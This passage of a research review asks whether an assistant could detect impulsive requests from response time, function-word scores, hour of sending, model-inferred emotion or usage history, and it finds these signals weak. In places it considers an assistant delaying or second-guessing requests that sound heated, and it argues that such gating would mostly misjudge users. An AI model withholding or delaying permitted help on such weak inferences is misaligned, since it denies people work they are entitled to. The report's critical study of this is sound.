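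The evidence therefore does not justify a classifier that sorts requests into "System 1" and "System 2", because the same request can come from either kind of thinking and the two may differ only in degree. A graded estimate would be more defensible than two labels, but it would still need a better signal than speed. Based on the averages and spreads that Forst and Glöckner report, response time would separate their two groups with an AUROC of about 0.74, assuming the times roughly follow a bell curve. Those times were averaged over 60 choices by people following explicit instructions, and the time taken for a single choice would separate the groups less well.

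The distinction between impulsive and considered requests holds whether thinking involves one mental process or two, since someone can overlook a residence permit in either case.

### Function words and the "analytic thinking" score

Wording might seem more promising than speed, and there is already a widely used score for it. LIWC, short for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, is a program that counts words in psychological and grammatical categories. Its "analytic thinking" score uses only function words, the small words such as "the", "of" and "I" that connect the others. Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*, published the formula behind it:

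score = 30 + articles + prepositions − personal pronouns − impersonal pronouns − auxiliary verbs − conjunctions − adverbs − negations

Each term is a percentage of all the words in the text, and the 30 keeps most scores positive. LIWC converts the result into a percentile from 1 to 99. A high score indicates formal prose about objects and categories, and a low score indicates personal stories.

Pennebaker and colleagues derived the formula from over 50,000 admissions essays by 25,975 students at a large American university. An essay with average percentages in every category would score 16. "Write my resignation email, I'm sending it tonight" has eight words, including two personal pronouns, one impersonal pronoun and an auxiliary verb (the program counts "I'm" as both a pronoun and a verb). If "tonight" counts as a content word, the message scores −20. "Draft a letter of resignation to the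 director of the clinic" scores about 85, though the same person could send either message after the same amount of thought.

LIWC's documentation warns that very short texts may not contain enough information for a meaningful score, and researchers often exclude texts of under 25 words. *The psychological impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on business leadership* (Mesquiti and Seraj, 2023) excluded 16.7 million Reddit posts this way, more than the 10.7 million in its final sample. Many requests to an assistant would also be too short.

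It is unclear what the score measures in longer messages. Pennebaker and colleagues validated it by comparing students' essay scores with their university grades, and found a correlation of about 0.2. Admissions test scores and school rank together explained 21.9% of the variation in first-year grades, and adding the essay score raised this to 23.0%. The essay score's correlation with parents' education was also about 0.2, so a developer who treated low scores as a sign of impulsiveness would disproportionately flag people from less educated families. The essays were also not spontaneous, since friends, relatives and teachers had probably read many of them first.

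Markowitz (2023), in *Analytic thinking as revealed by function words*, asked whether the score reflects cognitive ability or an interest in thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Across 500 people and two writing samples, the score was most reliably linked to need for cognition. This is closer to reflectiveness than grades are, but it is a lasting trait, and someone who enjoys thinking can still make an impulsive request.

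The score does change with circumstances. Mesquiti and Seraj applied it to calls in which chief executives discuss their companies' results with analysts. In April 2020, the month after the first American lockdowns, scores were 0.395 standard deviations lower than in March 2019. If scores follow a bell curve, a random call from March 2019 would score higher than a random call from April 2020 about 61% of the time. Mesquiti and Seraj interpret the drop as a shift towards more intuitive and less structured thinking. But the executives were also discussing different topics, and someone explaining how a pandemic has affected their staff will probably use more pronouns, however carefully they have thought about it.

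A better validation would have people write requests both in a hurry and after being told to deliberate, then test whether readers or software could tell the two apart. The topic and the writer would have to stay the same, because both affect the use of function words. When the same students wrote two admissions essays, their use of a given word category in one essay correlated at only 0.22 to 0.40 with their use of it in the other.

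An assistant could look for reasons in the message instead of small words. A user who explains why they are resigning seems to have thought about it, but they may have come up with the reasons after deciding. In *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* (2025), De Neys argues that justifying a response is one of several functions of deliberation. The cheerful man who forgot his residence permit could easily write a paragraph about the freedom of freelancing after making up his mind.

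### The hour and the person's own clock

Random assignment is useful in experiments on time of day because, in everyday life, people who write at 1:40 a.m. differ in many ways from those who write at noon. Kouchaki and Smith's *The Morning Morality Effect* (2014) reported that people cheated more in afternoon sessions than in morning ones, which might suggest that self-control runs down during the day.

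Gunia, Barnes and Sah (2014) complicated that conclusion in *The Morality of Larks and Owls* by accounting for chronotype, a person's natural sleep timing, which ranges from early "larks" to late "owls". In one experiment, participants came to the laboratory either early in the morning or after midnight, rolled a die in private and reported the result, knowing that higher numbers earned more money. Honest reports should average 3.5. Larks' reports averaged 3.86 in the morning and 4.55 at night, while owls' averaged 4.23 in the morning and 3.80 at night.

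With larks and owls weighted equally, the average was 4.05 in the morning and 4.18 at night, a difference of only 0.13. At night, larks and owls differed by 0.75. Knowing the hour but not the chronotype would therefore have helped very little in identifying who was exaggerating. The experiment measured honesty, which is not the same as reflectiveness, since someone can think carefully before lying about a die roll.

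Bodenhausen's *Stereotypes as Judgmental Heuristics* (1990) bears more directly on how carefully people think. Morning types relied more on stereotypes when he tested them later in the day, and evening types did so in the morning. However, in *Time of Day Effects on Problem Solving* (2011), Wieth and Zacks found that students solved more insight problems, which require seeing a question in a new way, at their less favourable time of day. Performance on step-by-step analytic problems did not differ reliably by time of day.

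Leone and colleagues (2017) studied decisions outside the laboratory in *Time to Decide*, using records from an online chess server. The server recorded how long each move took, and a computer could evaluate the move's quality. Players moved more slowly and accurately in the morning, and faster but less accurately later in the day. Their overall performance did not change, presumably because the time they saved made up for the accuracy they lost. Deciding faster and less accurately is therefore not necessarily a worse strategy when time is limited. Because the players chose when to play, the study is weaker evidence about cause than a randomised experiment.

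The same hour affects people differently partly because it falls at different points in their day. At 1:40 a.m., someone who got up at 5 a.m. has been awake for nearly 21 hours, and someone who got up at noon for less than 14. Their body clocks, which affect alertness separately from time awake, may also differ. To interpret the hour, an assistant would need to know when the user usually sleeps and when they last slept, which a time stamp doesn't show.

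### From timed choices to typed requests

Most of these experiments involve small decisions that take seconds. Typing a request usually takes longer, and the distinction between fast and slow thinking may be much less meaningful by then. In *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* (2016), participants typically took 15 to 35 seconds to answer an extended set of reflection questions. The study concludes that practically all decisions of that length involve some deliberation. More and less intuitive answers still differed in speed as predicted, but there were also large differences between individuals. For typed requests, the user's typing speed and device would add more variation.

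Experimenters also know things about a choice that an assistant doesn't. Krajbich and colleagues could correct for difficulty because they had set the payoffs and watched each person make dozens of similar choices. An assistant doesn't know what alternatives to resigning the user has, let alone how much the user values them.

How sure people feel about an answer may be more informative than how quickly they give it. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (2023), participants gave a first answer, rated how right it felt and then had a chance to rethink it. First answers they later changed had an average rating of 3.86, compared with 5.35 for those they kept. The ratings correlated only weakly (−0.17) with how long participants took to start answering. An assistant might therefore learn more by asking "How sure are you about this?" than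 by timing the reply, although someone acting on impulse can also feel very sure.

Timing a decision also requires knowing when it began. In the laboratory, experimenters start timing when the options appear on the screen. An assistant can measure the time between its message and the user's reply, but the nurse who decided to resign in March started thinking long before she opened the conversation.

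## Tests of emotion inference against annotators and users' own reports

A language model can use the whole meaning of a message, unlike methods that rely only on timing or word counts. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests of emotional understanding to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests in the original validation studies.

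Questions in these tests typically describe a situation in a few sentences and ask what someone in it is likely to feel, or which response would help most. The answer key comes from emotion theory or from experts. A high score therefore shows that a model can identify what people usually feel in a given situation. The usual pattern would support a guess that someone resigning at 1:40 a.m. is upset, but that guess would be wrong about the nurse. The test questions also supply the situation, which the resignation message leaves out.

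### Benchmarks built from people's own accounts

*Fluent but Unfeeling*, by Shu, Joshi and colleagues, tested 14 language models against writers' own words for their feelings. The researchers collected 33,679 Reddit posts in which the writer names a feeling, in phrases such as "I feel afraid", then removed the emotion word and had the models fill the gap. The posts averaged 259 words and together contained 251 different emotion words. GPT-4o, the best of the general-purpose models, gave the writer's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% if the prompt included four similar posts as examples.

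Exact matching is a harsh standard because "angry" and "furious" mean nearly the same thing. Shu and colleagues also described each word by ten yes-or-no features, which record whether people associate it with each of eight basic emotions, with positive sentiment, and with negative sentiment. GPT-4o matched the author's word on all ten features for 39% of the gaps, or 44% when given examples. On a sample of 1,000 posts, it did no better with the full post than with an excerpt about a quarter as long. Telling the models to think step by step made most of them worse.

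Some of the errors matter for judging whether someone is acting in the heat of the moment. The models' labels were often milder than the author's own word, such as "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified". The models also overused "anxious" and "frustrated" where people had written more varied words, including "annoyed", "restless" and "panicked".

Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the post's author disagreed, and asked three emotion experts which word fitted better, without telling them which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. They found both equally good for 5, and all three chose differently for the other 22. The experts agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (a multi-rater kappa of 0.21), so their preference is weak evidence that the model was right. But it shows that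 a model can do well by outside judgement while missing what the author reported.

Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, collected both kinds of label for the same events and tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The people involved wrote 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events with a chatbot's help and labelled their own emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five outside readers each did the same labelling from the text alone.

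CAREBench draws on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from how a person evaluates an event: how much it matters, whether it fits their goals, how certain it is, who is responsible and how much control they have. Participants and readers explained these evaluations in their own words and rated them on 22 scales before labelling any emotions. To do well at every step with the furious woman, a model would have to infer that she blames her employer, feels able to do something about it and is angry.

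Sun and colleagues found that the stronger models matched or beat the human readers on some tasks but fell short at explaining people's evaluations and at recognising positive emotions. A model that did well at one step did not always do well at the next. They also replaced a person's own explanation with one from a reader who had judged the event differently, to see whether a model's predictions would change accordingly. Models that predicted emotions well did not always respond as expected. Sun and colleagues suspect that some models rely on associations between kinds of event and kinds of emotion, so they would score well on typical cases but fail on unusual ones.

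The human readers made systematic errors too. They tended to rate events as more urgent than the people involved did, and a reader with that tendency could easily read too much into the word "tonight" in the resignation message. They also reported most emotions less often than the people involved did, but were relatively more likely to see loneliness, panic, guilt and confusion. At least 227 of the 1,000 accounts involved both positive and negative emotions, as resigning might for someone who is both relieved and frightened. A system that returns one emotion per message would miss either the positive or the negative emotion in these accounts.

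### A usage label with low precision

Benchmarks use texts that researchers selected because they contain an emotion. In ordinary use, most messages are about something else, so false positives become a bigger problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) had this problem in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which used 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used GPT-5-mini to label each user message as "Asking" (for information), "Doing" (requesting a task) or "Expressing" (sharing emotions, statements or reflections). They then gave each conversation the most common label among its messages.

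To check the classifier, one author labelled 194 conversations without seeing its answers. The author and the classifier agreed on 81% of them, with a kappa of 0.55. For Expressing, the classifier's sensitivity (recall) was 78%, but its precision was only 35%. In nearly two thirds of the conversations it labelled Expressing, the author thought the user was mainly asking for information or requesting a task.

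Errors this large can change what a company believes about its users. By the end of the period, the classifier labelled about a fifth of conversations in each country as Expressing. If its error rates were the same throughout, the share by the human reader's standard would be 20% × 0.35/0.78, or about 9%. This estimate is rough because the small sample contains few expressive conversations, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also describe the classifier's figure as a noisy upper bound.

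Their explanation applies to assistants generally. One of them read 400 conversations that the classifier had labelled as expressive and found that nearly all contained a request. What users disclosed was usually part of what they needed help with, as when someone listed their symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. A user who tells the assistant that her employer has underpaid her three times may be venting, or may be supplying facts for a letter she wants written. The Expressing label describes how people use ChatGPT rather than what they feel, so this is not strictly a test of affect inference. The finding also depends on one person's reading, and a second reader might have agreed with the classifier's label on some conversations.

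### Whether the same words get the same score

A developer can check whether a score is repeatable before checking whether it is accurate. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) tested repeatability at the research arm of the telecoms company Orange. They divided 15 anonymised Polish call-centre conversations, 52 minutes in all, into 552 segments. Three models that accept audio (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored every segment four times from the same recording and transcript, with the same settings. The scores covered 213 metrics, from word counts to arousal, engagement and cognitive style.

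Krzemińska and colleagues measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which compares how much scores differ between segments with how much they differ between runs on the same segment. If B is the variation between segments, W is the variation between runs and k is the number of runs, then

ICC for one run = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

ICC for the average of k runs = (B − W) / B

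An ICC of 1 means every run gives the same score, and a value near 0 means a segment's score in one run barely helps predict its score in the next. The researchers counted 0.9 or more as excellent. With four runs, B = 11 and W = 1, the ICC is 0.71 for one run and 0.91 for the average, so averaging can raise a metric's reliability from mediocre to excellent.

Only 31 of the 213 metrics (15%) had excellent single-run repeatability in all three models. Averaging the four runs increased that number to 89.

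The two figures apply to different uses. An assistant deciding how to answer a resignation request would normally score it once and act. If a second run could easily have given a different score, the first is a poor basis for treating this user differently. Someone studying thousands of past calls can tolerate more noise, because random errors largely cancel out. They could use an unstable frustration score to find out whether customers become more frustrated after a long wait, without knowing which customers were frustrated. Krzemińska and colleagues stress that stability after averaging cannot justify a decision based on one reading. A company could run the model four times on every message, at four times the cost, but averaging would not remove any mistake the model makes consistently.

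The most repeatable metrics were mostly simple counts. The number of words in the current turn had a single-run ICC of at least 0.998 in every model. Of the 64 metrics related to emotion, only 8 reached 0.9 in GPT-4o audio, 3 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Overall valence was fairly repeatable, at 0.88 to 0.93. But the score for a shift in arousal, which a developer might use to detect a user getting worked up, had single-run ICCs of 0.17, 0.01 and −0.05. The four-run average reached only 0.46 in the best model.

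The number of metrics with excellent single-run repeatability rose from 46 in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 126 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but among the metrics meant for personalisation it fell from 11 to 4. Even among the 31 metrics that repeated well in all three models, only 9 had nearly the same values in each. A company that switches to a new model would therefore have to test its scores again, and a threshold it chose for the old model might flag different people.

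There are reasons not to read too much into the worst figures. The ICC is low whenever segments differ little, and customers' arousal may hardly have changed in routine calls averaging three and a half minutes. The same models might give more repeatable scores in heated conversations. All three are also well behind current models. But repeatability is only a minimum requirement, because a classifier that labelled every terse message after midnight as impulsive would be perfectly repeatable and still wrong about the nurse every time.

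### From counting emotion words to authors' own labels

Comparing scores with people's own reports of how they feel is a harder test, and the older methods did badly on it. For years, many researchers estimated emotion by counting words such as "happy" and "hate" with LIWC, the program behind the "analytic thinking" score. Ethan Kross and colleagues (2019) found no reliable relationship between these counts in Facebook posts and how the writers said they felt, although human judges' ratings of the same posts did predict the writers' feelings. In *The Language of Well-Being* (2020), Jessie Sun and colleagues recorded snippets of 185 people's everyday speech over a week and asked them several times a day how they felt. LIWC's emotion scores were not significantly related to the answers.

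Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked whether human readers and language models could do better. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted 729 of their own posts and marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it as neutral. Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the same instructions.

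The researchers summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is low if either is low. They calculated it for each emotion and averaged the scores, so a rare emotion such as grief counted as much as a common one. This average, called macro F1, was 0.40 for the models, 0.32 for readers who resembled the author and 0.28 for other readers.

The models' advantage came almost entirely from sensitivity. They found 50% of the emotions that authors had marked, compared with 29% for similar readers and 24% for other readers. Their precision was 38%, compared with 38% for similar readers and 36% for the others. The models named more emotions, but each label was about as likely to be right, so the F1 score overstates their advantage for a system that acts on its labels.

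Readers similar to the writer identified emotions better than dissimilar readers did, and the difference was statistically significant. This suggests that reading emotion depends partly on familiarity with how people like the writer express themselves, which is one reason to expect unequal errors across dialects. Telling the models the writer's demographic details improved their labels only marginally.

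These models are now old, so their scores don't show what current ones can do. The task also differed from an assistant's. People marked the emotions that their own posts expressed, sometimes nearly a year after writing them, and people often post something more cheerful or more outraged than they feel. More than half of the posts included images as well as text.

### Two weeks of users' reports

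The study closest to an assistant's situation is a field study of PAIR, an app that talks people through everyday emotional events. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 people used the app for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, estimated their emotions.

In each session, the user described an event by typing or speaking, then rated their own valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control they felt) on scales from 1 to 9. The model estimated the same three ratings from the description, and the app hid these estimates so that they could not influence the user. After a short supportive conversation, the user rated their feelings again. The model also had a summary of the user's personality and circumstances, one earlier event with the user's own ratings,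 and notes from previous sessions.

| Dimension | Correlation with user's rating | Average error (points) | Kappa for high versus low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.669 | 1.20 | 0.539 |
| Dominance | 0.538 | 1.30 | 0.430 |
| Arousal | 0.236 | 1.65 | 0.154 |

Claude Opus 4.8 predicted valence better than a method that looked up each word's typical valence. On the same descriptions, the word-based method reached a correlation of 0.318, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.640 with a plain instruction and 0.669 with a prompt that led it through the steps of appraisal theory. For arousal, the word-based method's correlation was 0.016, so the words' typical arousal was almost no help in predicting it.

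The arousal estimates were weak even with the better method. If users and the model each rated half of the sessions as high in arousal, a kappa of 0.154 would mean that they agreed on about 58% of sessions, compared with 50% by chance. For valence, they would agree on 77%. Quan and colleagues tried other cut-off points between high and low arousal, but none raised kappa above 0.21.

This is a serious weakness in a system meant to notice when someone is acting in the heat of the moment. Anger and dejection are both unpleasant and differ mainly in arousal. In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein argued that intense states such as anger, pain and craving can lead people to act against interests they recognise. If he is right, an assistant handling the resignation message needs to know how intense the user's feelings are. A good valence estimate would show that the user is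 unhappy, but so are many people who have planned their resignation for months.

Eight of the 19 users noticed the same weakness, describing sessions in which PAIR had recognised the kind of emotion but misjudged its strength. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Others found that PAIR had underestimated how strongly they felt. Someone who is fairly calm and enjoys complaining may use strong words, while someone shaking with anger may send a terse message with no emotion words.

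The estimates were also biased after the conversation. The model's second arousal estimate averaged 1.1 points below the user's own rating, although Quan and colleagues had designed the prompt not to presume improvement. Users who started out anxious reported calming down by about half a point, but across all sessions arousal rose slightly, mainly because people who started out calm or dejected became more energetic. An assistant with the same bias might discuss a resignation with someone for ten minutes and wrongly conclude that they had calmed down.

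Some of the gap may have causes other than the model. How activated one feels is hard to rate from 1 to 9, and people may use the scale differently, which would weaken the correlation for any method. The app also converted speech to text before estimating anything, so the model never received tone of voice. A system that did might judge arousal better.

In other respects, the conditions favored PAIR. Its users had agreed to describe their emotional lives to it, and they supplied much more context than a request like "Write my resignation email" does. They were also 18 to 33 years old, mostly familiar with AI, and not receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment. It is unknown whether the figures would hold for a broader group of people asking for help with ordinary tasks, but a short request gives a model less context.

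### Feeling understood and learning what to write

After each session with PAIR, users rated how well it had understood them, and the average was 5.45 out of 7. These ratings were almost unrelated to the accuracy of PAIR's emotion estimates. Their correlations with the size of the error were −0.014 for valence, 0.029 for arousal and 0.101 for dominance. If accuracy and feeling understood were strongly linked, these correlations would have been clearly negative.

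Users never saw the numerical estimates, so they were rating the conversation. They described feeling understood when PAIR asked about the situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. Because 96% of the ratings were 5 or higher, they varied little, and the study could have missed a modest relationship between ratings and accuracy. Still, a company could not use such ratings as evidence that its system's estimates are accurate. A lack of complaints would not be good evidence either, because the app invited a correction only after a low rating, and users wrote one in just 4% of sessions.

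The users also adapted to PAIR. Nine described changing their wording or approach because of how it responded. One softened her language so that it would stop exaggerating her feelings, while another began stating outright how strongly she felt because its first interpretations were too flat. A third kept the opening message short, having learned to expect follow-up questions. Users' initial descriptions became about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly 36% shorter between the first day and the last. Krzemińska and colleagues cite earlier work by Eiband and colleagues in which people changed how they communicated once they expected a system to analyse their input.

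This makes wording a less stable signal than a one-off test suggests. A short message may reflect urgency when it comes from a new user, but an experienced user may write short messages out of a habit learned from using the system. A classifier trained on new users' messages could therefore misread the same people two weeks later. The problem would be worse if the assistant delayed requests that sounded heated. The cheerful man and the furious woman could learn equally easily to ask calmly for a resignation letter when they wanted it immediately, so the system would mostly delay people who had not yet learned to do this.

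In PAIR, the error in the valence estimates did not reliably decrease over the two weeks, even though notes from earlier sessions could have shown the model what was normal for each person and recorded how its estimates had differed from the user's ratings. Twelve users said that the app had forgotten earlier context. It also sometimes recalled things at the wrong time. One user said it treated an event from three days earlier as current, even after a correction. If an assistant treated a settled quarrel between a user and their manager as current, it could mistake a planned resignation for an angry one.

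### What accurate emotion estimates would leave open

Better models, or access to tone of voice, may well solve the problem with arousal. To see how much this would help with reflectiveness, suppose that 30% of people who ask for a resignation letter are highly aroused, and that 20% of their requests are impulsive, compared with 5% of everyone else's. Then 9.5% of all the requests are impulsive. In this invented example, arousal and impulsiveness are quite strongly linked.

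A perfect arousal detector would flag the 30% who are highly aroused, but 80% of the people it flagged would have thought the matter through. It would also miss 37% of the impulsive requests, because those come from people who are not highly aroused.

If a detector with PAIR's kappa of 0.154 flagged the same number of people, only about 41% of them would be highly aroused. If its errors were unrelated to impulsiveness, about 11% of the flagged requests would be impulsive, barely more than the 9.5% among requests chosen at random. On these assumptions, even a perfect detector of arousal would raise precision only to 20%, because whether a request is impulsive also depends on what the person has considered.

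Measuring more dimensions might not close the gap. A feeling of control, which dominance measures, is not a reliable sign that a person has a plan, since the cheerful man who has forgotten his residence permit also feels entirely in control. The evaluations in CAREBench are closer to thought than an emotion label is, and they include how certain a person is about their situation, but he would probably rate himself as certain too.

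Participants in these studies weren't asked what they had weighed before acting, so the results can't show how strongly emotion and reflectiveness are related in real requests. PAIR's format would suit a study of this, because its users rated their feelings as events happened and returned in the evening, when researchers could also have asked how they had reached any decisions that day.

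## Usage records: what hour and history reveal

The PAIR study had only 19 users, whereas usage records cover millions of messages that people wrote for their own purposes. Each message has a time stamp, so the records could show whether people write differently late at night. Their main weakness is that they rarely include the writers' own accounts of how they felt, let alone of what they had considered.

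### What people write at different hours

Dzogang, Lightman and Cristianini (2018), in *Diurnal variations of psychometric indicators in Twitter content*, collected 800 million tweets from the 54 largest cities in the United Kingdom, covering four years between 2010 and 2014. For each hour of the day, they measured how often people used words from 73 LIWC categories. Two patterns accounted for 85% of the differences between the categories' daily profiles. One began to peak at 5 or 6 a.m. and was highest from 6 to 10 a.m. Over the day, it had a correlation of 0.99 with the "analytic thinking" formula. The other was highest from 3 to 5 a.m., when people wrote more about death and religion and used fewer positive words.

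The morning peak in analytic language may reflect what people post at that hour rather than how carefully they think. When Dzogang and colleagues read some of the tweets from the peak, they found that people tended to be sharing updates, news stories and links. A headline has few pronouns, so it can score as analytic even if the person who posted it barely thought about it. Words that express tentativeness or draw distinctions might also indicate careful thought, and these were more common in the evening and at night, so the time when people seem most reflective depends on which words are counted.

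The 85% figure also describes averages over huge numbers of tweets. The researchers rescaled each word's frequency so that every day had the same average and spread, which hides how large the daily swings were. The figure therefore doesn't show how much you can infer about one message from the hour it was sent.

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar night-time pattern in 37.5 million conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, from January to September 2025. Software labelled each conversation with a topic, and "Religion and Philosophy" rose in the ranking from late night through dawn. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour. The paper suggests that users turn from productivity to inner reflection at night. However, it reports ranks rather than shares, so philosophy could rise in the ranking just because people stop asking about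 other things.

Neither study followed individuals, so both averages mix changes within a person with changes in who is awake. Suppose 90% of the people writing at noon usually have an analytic score of 60, and the other 10% usually score 40. The average at noon is 58. If the two groups are equally common at 2 a.m., the average falls to 50, although nobody's writing has changed. Dzogang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate the two explanations, because they anonymised the tweets during collection.

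In *Will things feel better in the morning?*, Bu, Bone and Fancourt (2025) analysed about 909,000 responses from 49,218 adults in England, who answered repeatedly between March 2020 and March 2022. People generally reported feeling best early in the morning and worst around midnight, but the difference was at most 10% of a standard deviation for symptoms of depression and anxiety, and 15% for well-being. If well-being scores follow a bell curve, a random midnight response would be worse than a random early-morning one only about 54% of the time.

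Even this small difference may not be caused by the hour. People chose when to respond, so a bad day could have led to a late response. The questions were also about the past week, so a passing mood could have affected the answers. The study covered only 6 a.m. to midnight, so it has no data for 1:40 a.m. Still, if an assistant suggests waiting until morning, the user's mood will probably be only slightly better on average, although the delay would also give them time to think.

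### Late-night conversations and depressive symptoms

In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) linked usage records to users' own reports of depressive symptoms. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 766 people donated their ChatGPT histories, which contained 187,093 conversations, and completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms over the previous two weeks. Of these people, 195 (25.5%) scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate symptoms. The PHQ-8 measures symptom severity and does not provide a diagnosis.

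The table shows average shares of each person's conversations, so heavy users count no more than light ones.

| Share of conversations | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | PHQ-8 below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Between 23:00 and 04:59 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| About mental health | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| About problems with other people | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| About loneliness or isolation | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Showing sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 2.0% | 0.7% |

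The night-time gap stayed about the same when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender, and when they used only the last 90, 60, 30 or 14 days before the survey. But people within each group differed much more than the groups did. Sehgal and colleagues report a gap of 0.36 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points, nearly three times the gap.

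The records don't show why people wrote at night. Sehgal and colleagues list insomnia, anxious rumination, loneliness, caring for someone, shift work and ordinary differences in routine as possible reasons. The other rows are less certain because they rely on GPT-4o-mini labels that the researchers did not validate. They also show that even people above the threshold had about 94% of their conversations on subjects other than mental health.

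Sehgal and colleagues then tested whether people's language could identify those above the threshold. Their best classifier used LIWC word counts from the user's messages and had an AUROC of 0.591. At its default setting, it had a precision of 0.341 and a recall of 0.487. In a sample of this size, it would flag about 279 people, of whom 95 are above the threshold, and miss another 100. Flagging people at random would give a precision of 0.255. The researchers consider the classifier too weak for screening, even though it could draw on a median of about 106 conversations per person.

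Results from Twitter show that the choice of hours matters too. *Depression alters the circadian pattern of online activity* (ten Thij, Bathina and colleagues, 2020) compared 688 users who had reported a diagnosis of depression with 8,791 random users. The diagnosed group posted relatively more (10%) from 7 p.m. to midnight, but 27% less from 3 to 6 a.m. A developer who treated activity at 4 a.m. as a sign of depression would have picked an hour when these users were less active than others. However, their posts at that hour were more self-focused and negative.

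Joinson, Haworth and colleagues (2025), in *Active night-time tweeting is associated with meaningfully lower mental wellbeing*, linked tweets to questionnaires from 310 members of a long-running British family study. A person's average posting hour over two weeks explained 1.9% of the variation in well-being, 0.7% in anxiety and 0.2% in depressive symptoms. But people whose average fell between 23:00 and 05:00 had predicted well-being scores about four to eight points lower than daytime posters, on a scale where three points is a meaningful difference. This large gap explains little of the overall variation because few people's average fell at night.

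### What one late-night conversation adds

The ChatGPT figures allow a rough calculation of how much the hour reveals. Suppose we pick a random person from Sehgal and colleagues' sample, and then one of that person's conversations at random. The chance that it took place between 23:00 and 04:59 is 14.2% if the person is above the symptom threshold and 9.7% if not. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of this evidence, is therefore 14.2/9.7, or about 1.46. The odds change as follows:

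odds before = 195/571 = 0.34

odds after = 0.34 × 1.46 = 0.50

probability after = 0.50/1.50 = 33%

One late-night conversation raises the probability that a user has moderate or worse symptoms from about 25% to 33%, so two out of three users with such a conversation would still have symptoms below the moderate level. A conversation at any other hour lowers the probability by only about one percentage point.

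The calculation uses the base rate in a sample of volunteers from a research website. If only 10% of users were above the threshold, a late-night conversation would raise the probability to 14%. The calculation also ignores what the person wrote. It gives every person equal weight, whereas a company that picked conversations at random would mostly see those of heavy users.

To interpret a run of late-night conversations, a developer would have to compare how common the whole run is among people with and without symptoms. Applying the ratio again for each further conversation would be a mistake. Ten conversations would multiply the odds by about 45 and give a probability of 94%, but a nurse on night shifts could easily have ten in a fortnight just because of her rota.

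The language classifier's flag was about as informative as the single time stamp. The classifier flagged 48.7% of people above the threshold and about 32% of the others, a ratio of 1.5.

All of this concerns depressive symptoms, not impulsiveness. Sehgal and colleagues did not ask what people had considered before making their requests, so the 33% can't be used to estimate the chance that a request for a resignation letter is impulsive.

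### Why a specialised model did better

Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, report a much higher AUROC of 0.88 at the same threshold score of 10. They used the PHQ-9, which adds a question about suicidal thoughts to the PHQ-8. They adapted Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model, to estimate users' scores from their first week of conversations with Ash, a mental-health app. They tested it on 422 users whose conversations were not in the training data.

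The topic of conversation is one likely reason for the difference. People use Ash to talk about their mood, sleep and daily functioning, which the questionnaire also covers, so some users practically answer it in conversation. In the ChatGPT study, only 3.5% of conversations were about mental health, so a model would have to find signs of depression mostly in conversations about other topics.

The two models were also trained differently. Tieleman and colleagues trained theirs on 3,111 users with questionnaire scores and another 2,413 with scores estimated by Claude Opus 4.6 or an earlier version of their own model. Sehgal and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to word counts from 766 people. Word counts largely miss the difference between "I can't sleep" and "my baby can't sleep", which a language model can detect.

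The populations also differed. In the Ash study, 81.8% of users scored 10 or more, which raises the precision but does not directly affect the AUROC. On the test set, the model had a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 64% and a precision of 91%, but flagging everyone would have given a precision of 80%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the precision would fall to 47% in a group like the ChatGPT sample, where 25.5% of people were above the threshold. Sensitivity and specificity might well be worse in that group, because those users mostly discuss other things.

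Nobody appears to have run both methods on both sets of conversations, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. The comparison suggests that weak results from word counts don't mean language models must also do poorly, but it doesn't show that a model can detect depression from ordinary requests.

The model is also less reliable for following one person than readers might expect from its AUROC. Its average error was about 4 points on a 27-point scale, while clinicians generally consider a change of 5 points meaningful. Its estimates tended towards the middle of the scale, and it placed only one of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms in the right severity band. Tieleman and colleagues say that it needs testing against changes within individual users before it triggers any alerts. They all work for and hold equity in Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The conversations are not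 public, which makes outside checks difficult.

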